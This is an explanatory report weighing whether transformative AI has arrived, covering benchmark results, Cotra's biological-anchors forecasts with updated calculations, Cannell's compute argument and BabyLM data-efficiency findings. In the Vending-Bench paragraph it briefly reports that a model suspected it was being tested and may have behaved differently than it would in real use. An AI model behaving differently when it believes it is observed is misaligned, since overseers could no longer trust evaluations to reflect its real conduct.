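AI developers have the best access to new models and the most experience using them, so a large economic effect might appear at these companies first. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, had not crossed the company's threshold for accelerating research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that Anthropic could not be confident of that so soon after METR's report.

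The disagreement is partly because METR's estimate is for a newer model that Anthropic was using internally, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability. METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling and its upper estimate is well above a doubling, so it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. OpenAI has made a more modest claim, which could be true even if its model hasn't doubled the laboratory's output. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

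Even a clear doubling would be some way from transformative AI. AI research involves a lot of programming, which current models do well, and few employers outside AI research have as much computing power or as many staff who know how to use it. Still, this is the strongest sign so far of a large effect on real work.

### What the same models can do

The same generation of models has reached or passed expert level in some fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

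According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes another experiment, in which the model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system. The companies chose these examples to advertise their products, but anyone with the files can check a formal proof or start up an operating system.

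ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its results are harder to interpret because scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and manages what it remembers. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the benchmark's standard harness and 97.7% with one suited to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra came from its own harness, which changes two settings. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher scores seem more relevant for judging economic effects, since a firm would use whichever harness worked best.

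Scores on simulated office work are lower. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks models on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries.

| Test | Type of task | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's harness | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 79% | Fable 5.2 |
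| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 45.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Fable 5 |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, and newer models may already have beaten some of them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, scored with partial credit. But the gap between mathematics and freelance work is too large for differences in scoring to explain.

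On the RLI, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so task length doesn't explain the gap. How easily a model can check its work is a more likely explanation. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that when results are easy to verify, public models can complete software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years about half the time. A ring design is harder to check, because the agent has to judge whether a client will like it.

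Spending on AI has risen with the models' abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is very fast growth for a company, but $40 billion is less than 0.04% of a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year. AI companies could therefore keep growing at this pace for some time before they had much effect on world output.

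### The case that general AI is already here

Some well-informed people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said so when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Latent Space's writers used more than 20 billion tokens of the model in practical tasks and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor, makes a more detailed case in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His best argument is the model's range. It made a short film with a twist ending, written entirely in code, and turned a small keyboard into a games console without any public instructions, each from a single prompt. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened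 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

Nobody knows yet whether that business would make money. Fable 5.2 did poorly in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which made the test, found that the model paid 40% more for stock and had trouble with its memory. The model also correctly suspected that it was being tested, so it may have behaved differently than it would in a real shop.

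Mollick's conclusion is compatible with the growth figures because his definition is much narrower than Cotra's. It leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A model could meet his definition and still not be able to replace many employees. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard by describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The RLI and Epoch's tests suggest no current model meets it. Cotra's criterion is harder still because it requires the economy to change.

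### Absent, undeployed or partial

The statement that transformative AI has not arrived could mean that AI models lack a necessary ability, that they have it but firms have not yet put it to use, or that they have part of it and are gaining the rest.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. An employee who never improved with practice would be of limited use in most jobs. However, the test dates from July, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has since called Astra a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

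Slow deployment is part of the explanation. Firms are still working out how to use existing models, and the labour market has begun to adjust. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expects AI to affect about 40% of jobs over time, improving some and eliminating others.

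But slow deployment can't explain why models fail at work they are given. In the RLI, an agent gets everything it needs to complete a project, and no manager, regulator or old computer system stands in its way, yet it still fails most of the time. The same is true of Epoch's tasks.

The evidence best fits a partial but growing ability to do paid work. Models can already complete some paid projects to a professional standard, and the share has risen about sixfold in less than a year. But partial automation has a limited effect on growth. Suppose AI could do 16% of all work for free, and the people it replaced were just as productive in the remaining 84%. Output would rise by about 19% (1/0.84 ≈ 1.19). Spread over ten years, that would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth. To sustain 30% annual growth, AI would have to take over a much larger share of work and keep expanding what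 the economy can produce.

### The lag between training and economic effect

A training run takes time to affect the economy. After training, the developer tests the model and prepares it for release, which probably took about five months for GPT-4.5. Firms then have to find uses for it, connect it to their software, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise jobs around it. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out for steam. AI should spread faster, since it runs on computers that firms already own, but developers also need enough chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year.

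This lag matters little for GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so firms have had almost four years to build products around it. Training it took about 20 times the lifetime figure, and the lack of any visible change in world economic growth is good evidence that it was not transformative. Later models have replaced it, and they too fail most tests of real work.

The growth figures show much less about recent models. Grok 4, which had the largest training run with a public compute estimate, came out in July 2025, so the 2025 figure covers less than six months of its use. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November 2026, so even if one of them were transformative, it would barely change the growth figure for 2026.

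Direct tests partly fill this gap. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the RLI projects, or five out of 240. Its set-up was weaker than the one for Fable 5, but it is hard to believe that a better one would have raised its score to that of a capable remote worker. Grok 4's training run, at about 500 times the lifetime figure, therefore did not produce a transformative model either. The newest models do better, but there are no public estimates of their training compute, so their results cannot be matched to a multiple of the lifetime figure.

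## What the record refutes and what it leaves standing

At least four claims about training transformative AI use the figure of 1e24 FLOP. Much larger runs have not produced transformative AI, which affects each claim differently.

| Claim | What would count against it | Effect of the record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A. About 1e24 FLOP is enough with the methods of the day | Competent runs above 1e24 FLOP that don't produce a transformative model | Refutes it |
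| B. With 2020 methods, the requirement lies in a wide band around 1e27 FLOP | Failures far above 1e27 FLOP, or a success far outside the band | Weakens it a little |
| C. Current methods need at least 1e24 FLOP | A transformative model trained with less | Fits it |
| D. Some learning algorithm could do it with about 1e24 FLOP | Evidence that the brain needs far more computation than Carlsmith estimated | Leaves it untouched |

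Claim B is Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. It is easy to confuse with claim A, which has no inefficiency factor. Someone who rejects claim A can still accept the other three claims.

### Claim A: 1e24 FLOP is enough with known methods

Google's PaLM passed 1e24 FLOP in 2022. GPT-4 used about 20 times that amount and Grok 4 about 500 times, and none of these models was transformative. Many developers have now failed, using different network designs, training data and post-training methods, so one developer's mistakes can't explain the result. A 1e24 FLOP run now costs only a few million dollars, which many companies could afford. If known methods could turn 1e24 FLOP into a model able to do any remote job, someone would almost certainly have managed it by now.

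These failures are also evidence against the claim as applied to 2020 methods. Developers in 2025 still knew those methods and had hundreds of times more compute. They could have missed a transformative model only if the whole field had dropped an approach that would have worked.

The refutation is weaker if the brain computes faster than the central estimate. The top of the plausible range for one lifetime is 1e26 FLOP, and only a few known runs have exceeded it, none by more than a factor of about five. The clearest cases are xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4. Nobody has tried a run anywhere near the 1e30 FLOP that Dettmers's estimate implies.

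Cotra didn't hold claim A. Her median was a thousand times higher, and she separately removed most of the probability her distribution had given to requirements around 1e24 FLOP or below.

### Claim B: a wide band around 1e27 FLOP

#### The efficient-markets argument

For that adjustment, Cotra applied the efficient-market hypothesis to AI research. The hypothesis holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so large and obvious bargains are rare. AlphaStar's training run of 1e23 FLOP cost about $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 1e26 FLOP would have cost about $1 billion, which several companies could have paid in 2020.

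If that had been enough for a transformative model, those companies were passing up an extraordinary profit. Cotra estimated that such a model would have raised the yearly value that machine learning added to the economy from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. She also thought such a sudden jump unlikely. Technology usually improves in stages, but this would have taken economic growth straight from 3% to 30%.

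To put numbers on the argument, she reduced the probability that each of her distributions gave to low requirements:

| Required training compute | Share of its probability kept |
|---|---|
| Below 1e23 FLOP | 0 |
| Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP | (log10 of the FLOP − 23) / 4 |
| Above 1e27 FLOP | 1 |

A requirement of 1e24 FLOP therefore kept a quarter of its original probability, 1e25 kept half and 1e26 kept three-quarters. The lower limit is the compute used for AlphaStar. The upper limit is 1e27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion at AlphaStar's price per FLOP. She thought that at this scale, companies' failure to try was no longer strong evidence that the compute would be insufficient. She then rescaled each distribution to add up to 1 again.

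This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon neural network distribution (which assumes feedback within seconds or minutes and has a median of 1e31 FLOP), and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra lowered the lifetime hypothesis's weight to account for the loss. She described the update as almost a factor of two, although a 30% loss alone gives a factor of only 1.4. Her 5% credence already includes this evidence, so any update on later evidence has to start from what was left.

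Byrnes (2021) pointed out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that nobody can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. This objection partly applies to Cotra's definition, because she allowed for methods that researchers could work out in two to five years. Companies' inactivity in 2020 is weak evidence against a method that would have taken them until 2025 to find.

The companies of 2020 also seem to have underestimated the value of compute. AlphaStar's training run was the largest of 2019, yet by 2025 xAI had used about 500 times as much compute to train Grok 4. If developers were that slow to see what larger runs could do, their failure to try one was weaker evidence than Cotra assumed. This matters less today because developers have tried runs of up to about 5e26 FLOP, and the failure of those runs to produce transformative AI is better evidence than a lack of attempts.

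#### Repeating the update with later runs

The calculation below applies the same kind of update to the runs since 2020. It is this report's approximation, not Cotra's. It replaces her skewed lifetime distribution with a normal curve for the logarithm of the required FLOP, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 5.

Her 2020 procedure removes about 35% of this curve, close to the 30% she reported for her own. It removes everything below 1e23 FLOP, which is about 21% of the curve, and its sloping discount between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP removes another 14%. The new update starts from the remaining 65%.

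Suppose that Grok 4's failure to be transformative rules out every requirement below 5e26 FLOP. The part of the curve above that point amounts to 52% of the original, which is 80% of what was left in 2020 (0.52/0.65). If the rival hypotheses lost nothing, a credence of 5% in the lifetime hypothesis becomes

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The table repeats this calculation for stricter assumptions.

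| Requirements ruled out | Share left of what survived in 2020 | Credence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5e26 FLOP, Grok 4's raw compute | 80% | 4.1% |
| Below 5e26, with a sloping discount up to 5e28 | 68% | 3.5% |
| Below 1.4e28, Grok 4's effective compute with three years of algorithmic gains | 63% | 3.2% |
| Below 1.2e29, Grok 4's effective compute with five years of gains | 52% | 2.7% |

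The first row is generous to the hypothesis because it doesn't adjust for Grok 4's algorithms being better than those of 2020. The second adds a modern version of the efficient-markets argument. A run of 5e28 FLOP would cost around $50 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP, which is near the limit of what a company might have tried. The other two rows use effective compute and assume that algorithms improve by 3x a year. The third row leaves out the first two years of gains because Cotra's 2020 requirement may already include them.

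The approximation is least reliable in the last row. Cotra wrote that her discount moved the median of the lifetime distribution from about 1e27 to about 1e28 FLOP, but the same discount moves the normal curve's median to about 2e29. Her curve must therefore have more of its probability just above 1e27, so a cut at 1.2e29 would leave less than half of her distribution, rather than 52%.

Her rounded figures also give a rough lower limit. If 70% of her original curve remained in 2020 and the new median was 1e28, then 35% of the original lay above 1e28. Since 50% lay above 1e27, 15% lay between the two. If the curve slopes downward from there, at most another 16% lies between 1e28 and 1.2e29. That leaves at least 19% of the original above 1.2e29, or about 27% of what remained in 2020. On her curve, then, the strictest cut would reduce the 5% credence to between 1.4% and 2.6%.

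#### How the rival hypotheses affect the result

These credences all assume that the other hypotheses lost no probability, but the short-horizon hypothesis would also lose some if requirements below 1.2e29 FLOP were impossible. Under a similar normal curve, with its spread chosen to match the 10% that Cotra removed in 2020, that hypothesis keeps about three-quarters of the probability that remained after that cut. Allowing for this raises the lifetime credence only from 2.7% to 2.8%.

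Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) goes further and treats the short-horizon hypothesis as ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and still aren't AGI. If that were right, fewer hypotheses would remain, and the lifetime hypothesis's credence after the cut at 5e26 FLOP would be 5.1%, slightly higher than before Grok 4.

Dismissing the short-horizon hypothesis seems premature. Its median of 1e31 FLOP is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute, even after counting five years of algorithmic gains. The hypothesis also concerns how quickly a model gets feedback during training, and a model trained on short tasks may still learn to do long ones.

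The speed of algorithmic progress affects both the lifetime hypothesis and the wider forecast. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check the growth rates that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had assumed. They had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 3x a year instead of the roughly 1.3x they had assumed.

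At the slower rate, Grok 4 would have only about 2e27 effective FLOP, and credence in the lifetime hypothesis would fall to 3.7% instead of 2.7%. Faster progress therefore makes Grok 4's failure to be transformative stronger evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, but it also brings the hypotheses that require more compute within reach sooner. When Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's model, an updated version of Cotra's, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030. Evidence against the lifetime hypothesis is thus compatible with an earlier date for transformative AI.

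#### Why so wide a distribution is hard to refute

The updates are small because the hypothesis made these failures likely. On the normal curve, after the 2020 discount, Grok 4's raw compute of 5e26 FLOP had only a 20% chance of being enough with 2020 methods, and 1e24 FLOP had about a 1% chance.

The middle 90% of the full curve spans about 16 orders of magnitude, from about 1e19 FLOP, the compute used to train the image classifier ResNet-152, to about 1e35, which is above the median of the medium-horizon neural network hypothesis. Cotra based the spread on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. This range may have fairly reflected how little anyone knew, but it also means that few results would be surprising.

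Training runs would have to keep failing to produce transformative AI up to about 4e34 effective FLOP to remove nine-tenths of the part of the lifetime distribution that survived in 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, developers would reach that level a little over five years after Grok 4. By then, the failures would also have removed most of the short-horizon distribution and about half of the medium-horizon one, so the lifetime hypothesis might not look much worse compared with its rivals.

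A success might not settle the matter either. Suppose a developer trained a transformative model with 1e28 FLOP in 2026. Six years of improvement at 3x a year is a factor of 729, so the same model would have needed about 7e30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is very close to the median of the short-horizon hypothesis, but also well inside the lifetime band, since about a third of the curve that survived in 2020 lies above 1e31. Supporters of either hypothesis could reasonably claim to have been right.

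### What a failed run tests

To produce a transformative model, a training run needs enough compute, an algorithm that can use it, and data or training environments that teach the necessary skills. If a run fails to produce such a model, something was missing, but the failure alone doesn't show what it was.

This matters for claim B because Cotra's requirement is a minimum that assumes suitable data and environments. A run of 5e26 FLOP on unsuitable data could fail even if 1e26 FLOP would have been enough with better data. The protein model ESM3 is an extreme case, since training a model on proteins with 1e24 FLOP doesn't test whether 1e24 FLOP can produce an AI that does office work.

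Changes in method can matter as much as large changes in compute. A model that failed at some task in early 2024 might have succeeded if it had been trained a year later with the new post-training methods and no more compute.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a developer's methods and data would have produced a transformative model if the compute had been sufficient. Each failure then removes half as much probability. For the cut at 5e26 FLOP, the credence falls from 5% to 4.5% instead of 4.1%. For the cut at 1.2e29 FLOP, it falls to 3.8% instead of 2.7%.

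Repeated failures are more informative if developers vary their methods. There have been many different runs of around 1e24 FLOP, so the case against claim A is strong. There have been very few near 5e26 FLOP, and the best-documented ones come from the same developer. Even a large number of runs might share a flaw, since most of the largest models are transformers that begin by learning to predict text. If that approach can't teach some necessary skill at any affordable scale, another hundred such runs would provide little evidence about how much compute a better approach would need.

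### Claim C: at least 1e24 FLOP with current methods

Nobody has trained a transformative model with less than 1e24 FLOP, so the record fits claim C. This is weak support, because nobody has trained one with more than that either. The record would fit the claim equally well if the true requirement were 1e28 or 1e40 FLOP.

Training runs that failed to produce transformative AI support a much higher minimum for the compute required than the brain's lifetime computation does. If Grok 4's methods and data were adequate, a transformative model built with those methods needs more than 5e26 FLOP, which makes a minimum of 1e24 redundant. The lifetime figure would have been more useful in 2020, when it was a reason to doubt that a model of GPT-3's size could transform the economy.

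Claim C may also stop being true. If a transformative model needed 1e28 FLOP today and that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop below 1e24 FLOP in eight to nine years.

A small model trained on a large model's output might provide an apparent counterexample sooner. If a developer trained a transformative model using 5e23 FLOP and examples from a model that had taken 1e27 FLOP to train, whether it refuted claim C would depend on whether the larger model's training compute counts.

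### Claim D: some algorithm could do it with 1e24 FLOP

Claim D is about what is possible, so the failure of existing algorithms can't refute it. Its main support is the human brain, which learns to do a person's work in about a billion seconds. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to reproduce what the brain does, and if developers can supply a baby's inherited head start with little extra computation, then an algorithm that learns from 1e24 FLOP should exist. Byrnes argues that such an algorithm might be very different from today's neural networks and that nobody has discovered it yet.

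Better neuroscience could weaken this support. If reproducing the brain's abilities took 1e21 FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimated, the brain would no longer be an example of learning with 1e24 FLOP. Another algorithm might still learn with that little computation, but there would be much less reason to expect one.

The record is evidence that the algorithm is hard to find, though not that the search is hopeless. Training costs have given developers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, and years of well-funded work haven't produced one that turns 1e24 FLOP into a capable remote worker. A single success would establish the claim, but the claim doesn't imply when to expect one.

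### Cannell's case that ability tracks compute

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, takes a more favourable view of the lifetime figure. In 2022 he argued that one number explains much of the difference in ability between learning systems, whether they are animals or machines. He called it net training compute:

net training compute = computation per step × number of steps

For an animal, this is roughly the computation its brain performs before it matures. Cannell's estimates include the following:

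| System | Net training compute |
|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1e11 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft-playing model | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Human | about 1e25 |

On this view, people are more capable than other animals mainly because they have large brains that train for a long time, and because language lets them learn from earlier generations. They don't have a learning algorithm that other primates lack. Cannell therefore expected AI to approach human ability as training compute approached the human level. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032 and expected human-level language ability around 2024, give or take three years.

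After OpenAI released GPT-4, Cannell noted that its training had used roughly a human lifetime's compute and called it a "proto-AGI". He thought it had more knowledge and a wider range of mental skills than any one person, but was worse than human experts at carrying out work. He concluded that developers probably had enough compute already and mainly needed better algorithms.

This view has had some success. Cannell made his forecast for language before GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 arrived within his range. More compute also produced models with broad abilities, rather than only better specialists. Anyone who expected language to need a special mechanism found in human brains would have made a worse forecast.

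However, the comparison with animals is too coarse to show how much compute a transformative model needs. Cannell's estimates span 14 orders of magnitude from the roundworm to the human. Across that range, compute and ability could be closely related even if every artificial system needed 1,000 times as much compute as a brain of similar ability, and claim A differs from the centre of claim B by that same factor of 1,000.

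There is also no agreed way to rank an AI model against an animal. Cannell placed VPT between a cat and a raven. He first wrote that it played Minecraft as well as trained people, but withdrew that claim after the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected. Shah would have ranked VPT well below a cat. The apparent relationship therefore depends partly on who does the ranking.

The models trained after GPT-4 provide a better test because their training compute far exceeds Cannell's estimate for a human. Grok 4 used about 50 times that estimate but completed only 2.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If ability closely followed compute, it should have done at least as well as a competent freelancer. GPT-5 is also hard to reconcile with a close link between ability and compute, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

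Cannell described compute as a limit on ability, not a guarantee of it, and thought any one run at the human level had only a small chance of producing AGI. He also expected hardware to reach the brain's level before software did. With these qualifications, his view fits the record, but it no longer implies that passing the lifetime figure should by itself have produced AGI. It becomes a version of claim D, with an added prediction that researchers will find the missing algorithms soon.

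There is also little sign that anything special happened when models passed the human figure. Astral Codex Ten identifies only two sharp changes in the trends of AI progress: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models can handle began to grow faster around 2024. Neither coincides with training compute passing 1e24 FLOP in 2021 or 2022, or with GPT-4 in early 2023. The 2024 change came with models that use more computation while answering. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3, but it also used nearly 70 times as much training compute, and a steady trend would produce a large improvement from that increase wherever the human figure lay.

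Cannell's forecast for AGI remains open until 2032. If the missing algorithms arrive by then, he will have been right that compute was no longer the main obstacle in 2023. If they don't, and training runs keep growing, it will be much harder to explain the gap between human learning and AI training as a short delay in software.

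## How current models and human learners spend their compute

GPT-3's training compute came to about a third of one human lifetime of brain computation, and Llama 3.1 405B's to about 38 lifetimes. Both totals hide a large difference in how the learner got there, because each is the product of two quantities:

total compute = amount of experience × compute per unit of experience

A brain does a great deal of computation on a modest amount of experience, while a language model does far less on each piece of text but processes vastly more of it. Their total computation can therefore be similar even though they learn in nearly opposite ways.

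### Tokens and compute per token

Cotra converted text into human time at about 3 tokens a second, roughly the pace of ordinary conversation. At that rate, a person would take in 3e9 tokens over a billion seconds. Dividing the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP by 3e9 tokens gives about 3.3e14 FLOP per token.

Training a dense language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.05e12 FLOP per token for GPT-3 and 2.43e12 for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for training the Llama model therefore implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

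| Learner | Tokens | Tokens relative to a person | FLOP per token | FLOP per token relative to a person | Total in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to age 32 | 3e9 | 1 | 3.3e14 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 3e11 | 100 | 1.05e12 | 1/317 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.56e13 | 5,200 | 2.43e12 | 1/137 | 38 |

Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as a person but 5,200 times as much text. Training compute grew by a factor of about 120 between GPT-3 and Llama, and nearly all of that growth came from training on more data. The number of tokens rose 52-fold, while compute per token only a little more than doubled.

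AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is a more extreme case. Its training run used about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of a human lifetime of brain computation, but covered 10,000 lifetimes of experience. It therefore used only 1e10 FLOP per second of play, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate.

The data gap is also the more certain of the two, because Llama was trained on 5,200 times as much text as a person takes in, however fast the brain computes. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 FLOP/s, a person uses about 3.3e12 FLOP per token, only slightly more than Llama. Llama's total would then be 3,800 lifetimes, and almost all of the excess would come from data. At the high end, 1e17 FLOP/s, Llama's total would be less than half a lifetime.

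Compute per token is a rougher comparison. The figure for a person includes all of the brain's computation, not just what it uses for language, so it also covers sight, movement and activity during sleep. The figure for a model covers both predicting a token and learning from it, and nobody knows how to divide the brain's computation between the two.

### Measured exposure to language

The figure of 3e9 tokens assumes reading without a break from birth to age 32, so it is much higher than the amount of language a person encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million words by age five, more than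 the 10 to 35 million implied by those yearly rates. Children's circumstances and the methods of counting both vary a lot.

Continuing the same yearly rates to age 32 gives a rough adult figure of 64 to 224 million words, before counting reading. Cotra puts average reading speed at about 4 words a second, so reading for an hour a day adds a little over 5 million words a year. Someone who grew up among talkative people and read for two hours a day from age 12 might reach 430 million words by 32.

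A mid-range estimate of human language exposure is 150 million words, or about 2e8 tokens at the usual rate of roughly 1.3 tokens per English word. GPT-3 was trained on 1,500 times that many tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B on 78,000 times as many. Across the range of estimates for human exposure, the ratio for Llama varies from about 28,000 to 190,000.

If a person learns from only 2e8 tokens, the compute totals don't change, but the brain's compute per token rises to 5e15 FLOP (1e24 FLOP divided by 2e8 tokens), about 2,000 times Llama's.

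### Counting the senses

A person also sees, hears and touches things, and counting this input can reverse the comparison. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. On the rough assumption that each fibre carries 10 bits a second, two eyes open for 16 hours a day deliver about 1.7e15 bytes by age 32. Llama's training text, at about 4 bytes per token, comes to 6e13 bytes.

| What counts as experience | Person to age 32 | GPT-3 relative to a person | Llama 3.1 405B relative to a person |
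|---|---|---|---|
| Text at 3 tokens a second without a break | 3e9 tokens | 100 times | 5,200 times |
| Language heard and read | about 2e8 tokens | 1,500 times | 78,000 times |
| Raw visual signal | about 1.7e15 bytes | 1/1,400 | 1/27 |

The answers differ by a factor of about two million because a byte of vision and a byte of text aren't equally useful to a learner. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before, and an hour spent looking at a wall delivers about as many bytes as an hour in a workshop. Text contains only what its writer thought worth saying, so a page of a chemistry textbook can hold the results of years of observation. But text poorly describes many things that any child learns by looking, such as what happens when someone tilts a full cup.

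People blind from birth get almost none of the visual signal, yet they learn language and enter professions, so the visual total can't be the amount of experience a person needs to do these things. For desk work, the number of words a person encounters seems closer to what matters, although it leaves out what even a blind child learns from touch, sound and movement.

### Training on a child's supply of words

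Developers have had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful, so a large data gap between models and humans might partly reflect a lack of effort to close it. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can do with a human amount of language. Entrants to its Strict track may train on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by adolescence. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, which corresponds to the first two to five years of life. The organisers provide a collection of text, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech, but most rounds have let entrants assemble their own.

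The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair (such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps"). A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

#### Close to Llama 2 on grammar

The first round drew 162 models. The best of them, ELC-BERT, learned from 100 million words and got a combined score of 0.74. Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 15,000 times as much text, scored 0.71.

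| Test | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS (preference for grammatical over superficial rules) | 0.47 | 0.26 |

ELC-BERT's lead came mostly from MSGS, so it doesn't mean that a small model had caught up with a large one. ELC-BERT was behind Llama 2 on GLUE, even though it got extra training on each GLUE task and Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. BLiMP is also a poor test of the value of more data, because 15,000 times as much text made no visible difference to the score. The result does show that a model can learn most ordinary English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

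The winner of the second round, GPT-BERT, scored 0.86 on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words and 0.81 when trained on 10 million. Only a third of its text came from the organisers' collection. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-style passages that a much larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from far more data than its limit allowed.

#### Behind children on harder tests

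Warstadt and colleagues describe the best model of the first round as only about 3% short of human performance on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, because the human figure in that comparison, a little under 0.9, is how often one person agrees with the expected answer. Pooling 20 people's judgements raises the figure to 0.96.

Small models also do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists care about most. On a test called PoSH-Bench, a model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65. Models barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. According to the PoSH-Bench paper, children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

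A child also hears most sentences once, whereas a model trains on the same text many times. The first two rounds allowed any number of passes, and the organisers' own baseline models in the first round made 20. From the third round, in 2025, entrants were limited to the equivalent of ten passes over a dataset at the full word limit. None of that year's new entries in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning method. The best new entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained under the new rule, scored up to 63.0.

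That round also exposed a more serious weakness. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded that training on so little text doesn't give a model a robust ability to learn from what is in its prompt. They therefore gave up on replacing the extra training on each GLUE task with zero-shot prompting, in which a model gets the question but no worked examples. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times the language a typical person encounters by age 32, and people plainly learn from a few examples with much less.

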